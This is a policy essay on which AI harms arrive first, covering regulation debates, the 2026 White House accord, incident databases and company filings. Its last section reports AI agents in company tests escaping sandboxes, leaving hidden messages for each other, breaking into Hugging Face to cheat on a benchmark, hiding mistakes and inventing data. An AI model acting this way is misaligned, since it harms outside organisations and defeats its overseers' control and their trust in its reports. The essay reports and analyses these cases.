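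Misuse is the exception. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, points out that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational change. The risk from misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. The paper recommends that governments build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, by paying people to find software flaws in hospitals and power grids as well as in tech products, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and setting up early warning systems.

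The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, tries to limit who has powerful AI, through measures such as licences or a ban on open-weight models. They think it fails because the techniques are widely known and open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. They also think it concentrates the market and leaves people unprepared when the restrictions fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor still support regulation, and they call the choice between it and the spread of AI "a false tradeoff". They favor transparency duties, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and taxes on AI companies to help fund journalism and the arts. They also give examples of rules that sped up adoption. The American ESIGN Act of 2000 helped online commerce by making electronic signatures legally valid, and the aviation regulator's 2016 rules on small drones gave businesses the clarity to start using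 them. They object to laws like the EU AI Act because treating a whole category as high-risk puts burdens on harmless tools. The hiring category, for example, includes software that merely reads scanned forms as well as software that makes decisions.

Others have since drawn conclusions from the "normal technology" label that opponents of regulation would dislike. Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* compares cloud computing with the railways that once carried 90% of American coal, and proposes applying the old remedies to it, including non-discrimination rules and, if necessary, breaking companies up. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that already exist, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality and concentration of power are far more important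 than catastrophic risks.

The weak point in this argument is resilience, which takes money and time to build. They admit that the US government has done little to build it, and they blame accumulated vetoes and procedures. Without that investment, a policy that favors resilience over restriction provides neither.

### From the Action Plan to the fight over state laws

American federal policy in 2025 rested on the assumption that the first harm would be lost benefits. President Trump's January order on AI was titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, as the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) notes in a paper for a hearing. In July the White House followed it with *Winning the Race*, a long list of instructions to federal agencies, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Agencies were to find and remove rules that held AI back,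 set up test zones where companies could try products under lighter supervision, and consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. The plan identified slow adoption by large organisations as the main bottleneck, a diagnosis similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

To address misuse, the plan also called for officials to evaluate the most capable models for national-security risks, and for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. So the plan assumed that the early harms would be benefits lost to red tape and a lead lost to China, followed by biological and cyber misuse. It contained little about discrimination and no real counterpart to the Commission's worry about job applicants.

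Attempts to override state laws took the same assumption much further. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would crush small companies, a claim about both lost benefits and concentration. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove it, objected that the ban would leave children and artists exposed. Her state had recently protected musicians against AI copies of their voices. Concern about everyday misuse, which already had victims, prevailed over a forecast of lost benefits, which had no victims who could lobby senators.

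Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband grants. The White House then proposed that Congress replace state AI laws with a federal standard and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the proposal by July. Overriding state laws without putting much in their place makes sense only if the harms states want to prevent are small or slow to arrive.

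### The White House accord

By the summer of 2026 the administration had begun to prepare for harms other than lost benefits. An order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced models. The details were confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish them.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for all AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

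- Companies monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix what it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the problems get solved.

The risks named are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in ways nobody intended. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. These cases fit poorly with the normal-technology view, in which risks arise when people deploy AI, because the trouble began while companies were still testing it.

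The accord therefore assumes that misuse and accidents involving the most powerful models will come first, possibly before the models are released. Its legal form still reflects the older worry about lost benefits. It creates no new duties, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. A government that feared accidents more than lost benefits would presumably have asked Congress for a law. The signatories did accept that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense.

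The commitments had no dates for two months, until the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold the first board committee review. The commitments remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the audit part of the December deadline just by hiring an auditor. Still, by setting dates, the administration is giving attention to harms that its 2025 plan had ranked below red tape.

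### Measuring what never happened

Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits that restrictions on AI prevent. They are probably right about a whole economy. Researchers have three methods for estimating these benefits for a single rule or product, but each has a serious gap.

They can compare places with and without the rule. Suppose coders' output in the country with the rule falls from 100 to 97 while output next door rises from 100 to 102. The estimated effect is minus five, on the assumption that both would otherwise have moved together. Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023 suits this method unusually well, because it came suddenly and lasted only about four weeks. The results disagree:

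| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) | Over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries | Output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered |
| *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) | Over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries | Less experienced coders briefly produced more and better work; experienced ones did worse on routine tasks |
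| *Beyond Code* (2025) | GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal | Access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4% |

GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky wrote the first two studies, and their results changed considerably with the larger sample. Beginners may have been losing time to a chatbot that was often wrong in 2023. A separate study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI earned returns about 9% lower during the block than shares in less exposed ones. That measures what investors feared, which can differ greatly from what companies lost. All four studies also describe people who lost a tool they already had, so they offer little evidence about a tool that never arrives, and none about current models.

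The second method counts launch delays. Several well-known products reached the EU late:

| Product | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | December 2024, in British English | March 2025 |

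An analyst estimates the loss from a delay by multiplying the number of people affected, the product's monthly value to each person, and the number of months. If twenty million people would each have gained €10 a month from an assistant that came five months late, the loss is €1 billion. But most of them could use ChatGPT in the meantime, so the monthly value should include only what the late product adds over the next best one, which may be close to nothing.

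Regulation may be only part of the reason some AI products reached the EU late. Bard's EU launch slipped after Ireland's data protection regulator said Google hadn't given it enough information, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for its own delay. But Britain kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU, and it got Bard and Claude on the same day as America. The wording of the law therefore can't explain why the EU got them later, though stricter enforcement or company caution might. Apple's European launch also added support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, which would have taken work regardless of regulation. The rules that companies blamed for these delays were privacy and competition laws, not AI laws.

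The third method adds up compliance costs. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, estimated that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth. The think tank had used cost figures from CEPS, a Brussels institute. Researchers there replied that it had applied the full cost far too widely, because only a small share of AI systems would count as high-risk and many firms already did much of the required work. Nobody can check this estimate or the Commission's own against what companies spend until the postponed duties begin.

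Compliance costs also leave out start-ups that gave up. The closest evidence on these comes from privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect, about a third of apps disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half. The law applied across a global store, so they had no clean comparison group of unaffected apps, and many of the lost apps may have depended on people's data. But a drop that large is hard to dismiss, and it is the best reason to think an AI law could cause similar unseen losses.

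When the benefits are this hard to measure, an analyst can instead work out how much good a rule would have to do to justify its cost. Stephen Gibson and Winston Tang of the Harvard Kennedy School discuss this method, called breakeven analysis. If bringing a hiring tool into line with the AI Act costs €14,500 and a wrongful rejection costs an applicant €5,000, the rule pays for itself once it prevents three wrongful rejections, leaving aside the yearly cost of oversight. Gibson and Tang think the possibility of near-existential harm justifies erring on the side of caution, and they want regulators to keep revising the rules as evidence comes in.

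### When accidents delay the benefits

Critics of this view accept that lost benefits matter but deny that rules are the main cause. An accident can take a useful product off the market faster than a regulator can. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, the company halted its driverless service across the country, and General Motors stopped paying for the project in December 2024. Waymo, a more cautious competitor, kept expanding.

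Narayanan and Kapoor compare Cruise and Waymo with Tesla and Uber and conclude that better safety helped cause commercial success. Four companies are too few to establish that, and General Motors also had to consider the expense of robotaxis. But in the Cruise case the accident clearly came first, and passengers lost the service because of it. Somebody who looked only at the suspended permit would have blamed the loss on regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite nuclear power, where a public backlash over safety is widely thought to have held the technology back in many countries.

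The companies seem to accept the point about trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the signing of the accord about the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended. He would likely have said this at such an event anyway, so his remark is weak evidence that distrust is slowing AI down.

Insurance offers a more concrete mechanism. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that AI-related losses are mounting on insurers' balance sheets and that some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. A hospital or bank that can't insure a system may decide not to use it, even if the law allows it to. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares this to shipping during the 2026 conflict with Iran, when insurers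 withdrew war-risk cover and shipowners stopped using the strait because the financial risk was too high. Nobody has yet measured how many AI projects have been abandoned for lack of cover, and Trout notes that specialist insurers and start-ups are entering the market to provide it. The trend is a particular problem for Howell because insurance was supposed to take the place of the rules. That requires insurers to be willing to sell it, which is more likely when someone has checked the systems for faults.

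## What the incident records show so far

To price AI risk, an insurer needs a long record of what went wrong and how often, like the ones motor insurers already have. Nobody keeps such a record for AI as a whole. The closest substitutes are public collections of incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. They are the best available evidence on the order in which AI harms have appeared, but small choices in how they are compiled can change the order they show.

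### Three collections built on the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies most on human judgement. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit things they happen to read. The AIID's definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event", so its entries include hazards, in which AI could have done harm, as well as incidents, in which it did. By mid-November 2026 its entry numbers had reached 1,828.

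The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates almost every step of its AI incident monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then repeat this for the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. The methodology lists the output as around ten entries a day in one passage and thirty in another. By September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, including a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security.

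The tracker run by researchers at MIT takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to label each one by cause, type of harm and severity. The researchers say the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. They warn that reporting is voluntary, so any pattern is only indicative. Because the tracker and the AIID use the same reports, a pattern that appears in both counts as one piece of evidence.

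The OECD and the AIID aren't fully independent either. *When AI Fails, What's Next? (2026)* describes both, and a third collection called AIAAIC, as sets of incidents reported in the news media. Their totals still differ widely. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

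Some of that gap reflects the OECD's wider reach, but some of it is repetition. The OECD's system adds articles to an event for four days, and an article that appears later is likely to become a separate entry. A death, the family's lawsuit and a feature about both could therefore appear as three entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

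All these collections also miss many incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to be included. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it, and get the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. Losses compound across the stages. As an invented example, suppose a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each stage and an unfair credit score has a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would end up in the database, but fewer than 2% of the unfair scores would.

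This bias leads the records to undercount harms from faulty products, which some people expect to come first. The drafters of the EU AI Act worried most about software that quietly misjudges job applicants and borrowers, and this kind of harm is the least likely to reach a newspaper.

### From biased searches to scams

In 2015 and 2016, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had few reports. An AIID analysis of press coverage found that the main topic in those years was racism and sexism in the results of popular search engines, followed by robots and self-driving cars. Over 2015 to 2018 as a whole, robots and cars were among the most prominent subjects. TIME reported in January 2026 that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were prominent until 2023. Most of these early cases were accidents in the sense used here, because a system did its job badly and nobody meant harm.

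Misuse then grew faster. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents caused on purpose has risen every year since 2021, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation has risen every year since 2022. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. TIME found that reports of malicious people using AI had grown eightfold since 2022, more than reports in any other group. Among accidents, reports of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of people harmed through their conversations with chatbots rose.

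The earliest cases in the records are accidents, but the pornographic deepfakes that gave the technology its name followed soon after, in late 2017. The order also reflects which technology people had at the time. Companies were already testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2015, when hardly anyone could clone a voice.

The later switch to misuse is mostly a change in each category's share of incidents, and shares are easy to misread. If robustness failures go from 40 of 100 incidents to 80 of 400, their share halves even though their number doubles. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* has the same limit because it sorts incidents into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall simply because reporters have started covering a new subject.

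*AI Hacking Incidents (2026)* lists 289 published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. It grades 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. The list includes phone calls with cloned voices, so it overlaps with ordinary fraud. Only 57 entries have two or more independent publishers.

These figures count reports, as the compilers stress, and a single publisher can change the totals. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft named together in one announcement that February. Publicity less easily explains the growing share of attacks in which AI did part of the hacking itself, rather than only helping a person. That share went from none of 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. An AI that broke into a company on its own would have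 made headlines in 2024 too, so the absence of such attacks from that year's list probably means they were rare. Better detection may still explain part of the rise.

### 148 entries, counted and recounted

The newest entries show how editing can produce an order of harms. The AIID added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and its editor sorted them into ten groups in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The table compares them with the 109 entries from the previous three months.

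| Group | February to April | May to July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 (20%) | 27 (18%) |
| Political influence | 16 (15%) | 25 (17%) |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 10 (9%) | 19 (13%) |
| Physical systems, such as robotaxis | 7 (6%) | 18 (12%) |
| Sexual images | 11 (10%) | 12 (8%) |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 (11%) | 12 (8%) |
| AI agents and hacking | 12 (11%) | 11 (7%) |
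| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 9 (8%) | 11 (7%) |
| Public bodies and automated decisions | 7 (6%) | 8 (5%) |
| Economic harm and profiling | 3 (3%) | 5 (3%) |

Scams, political influence and sexual images are mostly misuse, and make up 64 of the 148 entries (43%). Errors in formal records and failures of physical systems are mostly accidents, and make up 37 entries (25%). The other groups are mixed. For example, the chatbot group includes both people whose delusions a chatbot reinforced and people who asked a chatbot for help planning an attack.

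Atherton warns against reading them that way, since the groups partly reflect what the editors were researching. After reading about fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the country's local media, working backwards in time, to see what the international press had missed. The effect is visible in the titles, where 14 of the 25 political entries and one of the scams concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people.

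Without those fifteen entries, which reflect one editor's curiosity about one small country, political influence drops from the second-largest group to joint sixth, with 11 of 133 entries. The lead of misuse over accidents halves, from 18 points to 9.

The Kosovo cases are real, and leaving them out would make the record less complete, but nobody has searched most other countries as carefully. A similar search in Indonesia or Nigeria might find hundreds of fake political videos or faulty benefit decisions. For the previous batch, Atherton had searched news sources across south-eastern Europe, and many of the scams in it came from Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Kosovo.

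Physical systems had a similar burst. Their share doubled from 6% to 12% in three months, but at least nine of the 18 entries involve robotaxis, which Atherton names as another cluster. The share for agents fell from 11% to 7%, although the editor had noted a pronounced cluster of agent failures in the spring, and several more agent cases from late July missed the cutoff. Entries can also be added long after the incident. One added in this period concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after a facial recognition match, so a chart of new entries by month would place that arrest in the summer of 2026.

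### Counts and rates

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report a harm, how much AI is in use, and how often each use goes wrong. Data on the amount of use, or exposure, is most often missing. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then dividing harm by exposure in each. When exposure rises, they call the trend escalating if harm per use also rises and mitigating if it falls. Their two clearest examples compare 2024 with 2025 in the United States.

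| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes involving driverless cars | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 times |
| Miles driven (estimate) | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 times |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | down about 42% |
| Conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
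| Bad replies per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | down about 45% |

The crash figures come from mandatory reports to the American road safety regulator, and most of the crashes damaged property without injuring anyone. The mileage figures are less certain, because Mengesha and colleagues had to extend an industry estimate through 2025 using milestones that Waymo had announced. They still estimate a 91% chance that the trend is mitigating, meaning that driverless cars crashed less often per mile over time. Whether they crash less often than human drivers would need a separate comparison.

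The chatbot estimate rests on more assumptions. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that figure to their estimate of all American chatbot users. They then used OpenAI's data on how often its models answered such conversations badly, which they read as roughly 60% until July 2025 and 8% from October. This assumes every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's share of users was falling from about 80% to about 60%. They assign the mitigating label a probability of only 59%.

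If the estimate is right, the average conversation became safer, but the number of conversations with a dangerous reply rose by more than a million. Lawyers for the families and lawyers for OpenAI could both accurately cite the estimate to support their case.

The same method doesn't work for much of the misuse. Calculating a rate for deepfake investment scams requires knowing how many attempts people received, and nobody counts the ones that failed. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, but the FBI had not reported that figure before, so there is no earlier one for comparison. Older survey research suggests that under 5% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, so the true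 number could be about twenty times as high. A search of the AIID found 21 matching entries for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend in attacks on banks and insurers. The telecoms company Verizon, which collects breach data from investigators, recorded 927 breaches in the sector in one year and 1,300 in the next, but among large organisations the number fell from 117 to 50. The researchers suspect that the fall mostly reflects which cases reached Verizon. They also declined to classify the trend in wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, because no one publishes how many searches state and local police run.

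Other researchers have tried to fill these gaps with stand-ins. For cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens (2026)* uses California's records of autonomous miles. For deepfakes, it uses the number of people who have starred the main open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, along with Google search trends to separate real growth from bursts of attention. GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure because they miss users of commercial services, such as a gang that pays for voice cloning, and may include people who never use the tools they star.

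Rates also can't show which of two harms came first. Crashes per million miles and bad replies per hundred conversations have no common unit, so nobody can rank them. Dividing by exposure shows only whether one harm is getting better or worse.

### How large is large-scale?

Clear cases of everyday misuse appeared early. Whether such misuse also caused the first large-scale harm depends on the threshold and on whether separate crimes may be added together. The FBI's $632 million is a large loss for one year in one country, but it came from thousands of separate frauds, and SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident.

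Some individual schemes are also large. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used AI voice-changing software. According to the AI Incident Database, the group began operating in 2022 and defrauded more than 20,000 people of about $28 million. The scheme would count as large-scale misuse under a threshold of 10,000 victims.

One accident may match the Taiwanese group's fraud in scale. In February 2023 Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Far more people went without a warning than lost money to the fraud, but nobody knows how many of them a warning would have saved, so the size of the harm is unknown. The accident probably ranks above the fraud by number of people affected but below it by proven loss.

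### Harms that leave no incident

Concentration of power barely appears in these records. The OECD's definition of an incident covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment. Three companies slowly taking most of the business market for language models doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. A forecast that AI will cut jobs could at most count as a hazard, since nobody has lost a job yet. Once people do lose jobs, a reporter may not be able to tell which losses AI caused. Ledford (2025) examines how far these limits make incident trackers poor evidence on harm to labour.

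Five of the AIID's 148 entries (3%) fall under economic harm. One concerns pricing software that allegedly let Californian petrol stations coordinate their prices, and another concerns software that allegedly scored job applicants in secret. Only some of the five involve market power, and the pricing case is about rivals acting together rather than one company becoming dominant.

The few recorded cases of concentration tend to involve a sudden event and a victim with data showing the harm. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60% to 80%, and the outlets could see the drop in their own statistics and complain about it. A newspaper that lost 1% of its readers to chatbots every month would suffer a similar loss within ten years, but no single day's drop would be large enough to report.

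Incident databases don't record the benefits people lose when an AI system is unavailable, because they define incidents as harms from the development, use or malfunction of a system. If a database recorded Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT, for example, the entry would cover the privacy complaint against OpenAI but not the programmers who lost a useful tool.

These records show accidents first and then a surge of misuse, but they compare only two of the four families of harm. The lack of records on concentration or lost benefits is not evidence that those harms come later, or that they come earlier. Anyone arguing that they come earlier has to use other measurements, such as the labour share or comparisons of output with and without a rule, and those have problems of their own.

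### What companies tell investors

Company filings offer a check that doesn't depend on editors or reporters. American law requires listed companies to describe their material risks to investors, and they can face liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks companies warned about with what then happened. It covers 9,001 incidents from the OECD monitor, the AIID and AIAAIC, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and a human check on 100 incidents found very close agreement. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed both before and after the event.

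In half of those incidents (950), the company disclosed the type of risk neither before the event nor in its next filing. Disclosure varied widely by kind of harm. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, which include security holes, false information and unreliable performance. They covered it in 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, meaning damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Filings did not cover the type of risk in 38 of the 40 incidents that involved centralised power.

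The risk sections can also be read as forecasts, because a company has to name a danger before it happens. Companies had named 62% of the system failures in advance but only 1% of the social harms. The researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents to see what chance alone would produce, and got 54% and 29%. Companies were a little better than chance at anticipating failures in their own products and far worse at anticipating harm to society.

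Allmendinger and colleagues argue that investors care about a faulty product because it can bring lawsuits, recalls and lost sales. A publisher that loses readers because a company changed its algorithm rarely has a claim against that company. Similarly, when scammers run deepfake advertisements on a social network, the people they trick bear most of the loss, and 42% of fraud incidents were missing from filings. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers observed only what companies disclosed, so they couldn't measure what each incident cost.

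The share of incidents that company filings had not warned of fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mainly because companies began to list more kinds of AI risk after ChatGPT came out. Disclosure of social harms barely improved, and filings since 2024 have missed 96% of them. When an incident involved a type of risk missing from a company's filings, the company later added that risk only 9% of the time. Tesla, whose cars were crashing long before chatbots became popular, had warned of 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta.

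System failures lead in this sample, at 42% of the 1,901 incidents, while social harms make up 9%. In the AIID's latest entries, misuse leads instead. One reason for the difference is that the researchers kept an incident only if a listed company had provided or deployed the system. That rule excludes fraud committed with an unidentified tool but includes a crash involving a Tesla.

The selection also leaves out some of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were not listed companies, yet OpenAI has links to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's owner.

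Official reports may not fill the gap soon. Under the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Of the 1,901 incidents, the companies had reported 33 in their filings, fewer than 2%. The public learned of nearly all the rest through victims, courts or journalists. These sources work for a crash in a city street, but outsiders will seldom hear about a failure inside a developer's own test environment unless the company chooses to tell them.

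## Whether harm begins before or after release

Most AI rules apply when a company sells a system or puts it to use. Their drafters assume that harm starts when a system reaches the public. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the maker of hiring software must show that the software complies before selling it, but the law largely does not regulate the maker's experiments. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies voluntarily disclosed failures inside their own test environments, which gives reason to question the drafters' assumption.

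Regulators have good reasons to apply rules at release. A faulty model might mislead fifty engineers before release and fifty million people after it. Release is also a public event with a date, so a regulator can check whether the company tested the model first. Outsiders see very few of a company's experiments, and a rule covering all of them would burden a lot of harmless research.

People who think harm begins before release point out that a model has its abilities as soon as training ends, which can be months before any customer uses it. During that time the company runs the model on its own computers, often with fewer safeguards than the released version will have, because testers want to know its full abilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical company coup during this period.

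Harm before release isn't new. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was still testing killed a pedestrian. But Uber had deliberately put the car on a public road, where traffic law applied, whereas the AI companies in 2026 believed their tests couldn't affect anyone outside.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach, and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the isolation and, without being told to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

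Over several days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

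The trouble started in May, during training, when agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise what it meant. Staff closed the route they knew about and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert.

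OpenAI thinks the models were trying to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 tasks in the 898-task test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Training had also reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, and the agents rarely gave up. They gained nothing from the break-in, because many already had the answers that OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted.

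Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. The company called the episode a "warning shot".

### Disclosures from Anthropic and other companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The six runs involved three organisations, and the number of cases later rose to four. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that Claude had made public. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by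 the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm running the tests had left the connection open, so the models hadn't broken out of a sealed environment. Because of what they had been told, they took the real companies they found for part of the exercise, at least at first.

Meta disclosed a case of its own soon afterwards. In September, OpenAI described six more incidents from the previous six months, in which agents invented data, hid mistakes or moved files onto the public internet without permission. All six involved systems still in development. OpenAI announced them together with a new system for reporting such behaviour (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

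Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The total includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so it isn't a count of break-ins.

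The total also depends on how many tests the companies run. In Anthropic's review, a model ended up inside someone else's systems in about one run in 23,500. In a different test, the company's newer model, Opus 5.5, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but it could not complete the tasks in that test without escaping. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

### The EU's research exemption

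The EU AI Act's duties for developers of the most powerful models seem to fit these events well. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission counts loss of control and cyberattacks among them, according to Fortune (2026). But it is unclear whether the duties apply to a model that has not been released.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. Read literally, this permanently exempts the main model in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. A company's most capable model could then have the fewest duties. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI's first account of the incident (OpenAI (2026)) distinguished it from the "pre-release" model. Whether the definition covers each model may therefore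 depend on whether that model was already on sale on the day of the test.

The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Somebody could argue that OpenAI's test became real-world testing once it reached Hugging Face, but the drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind, and OpenAI didn't plan a real-world trial.

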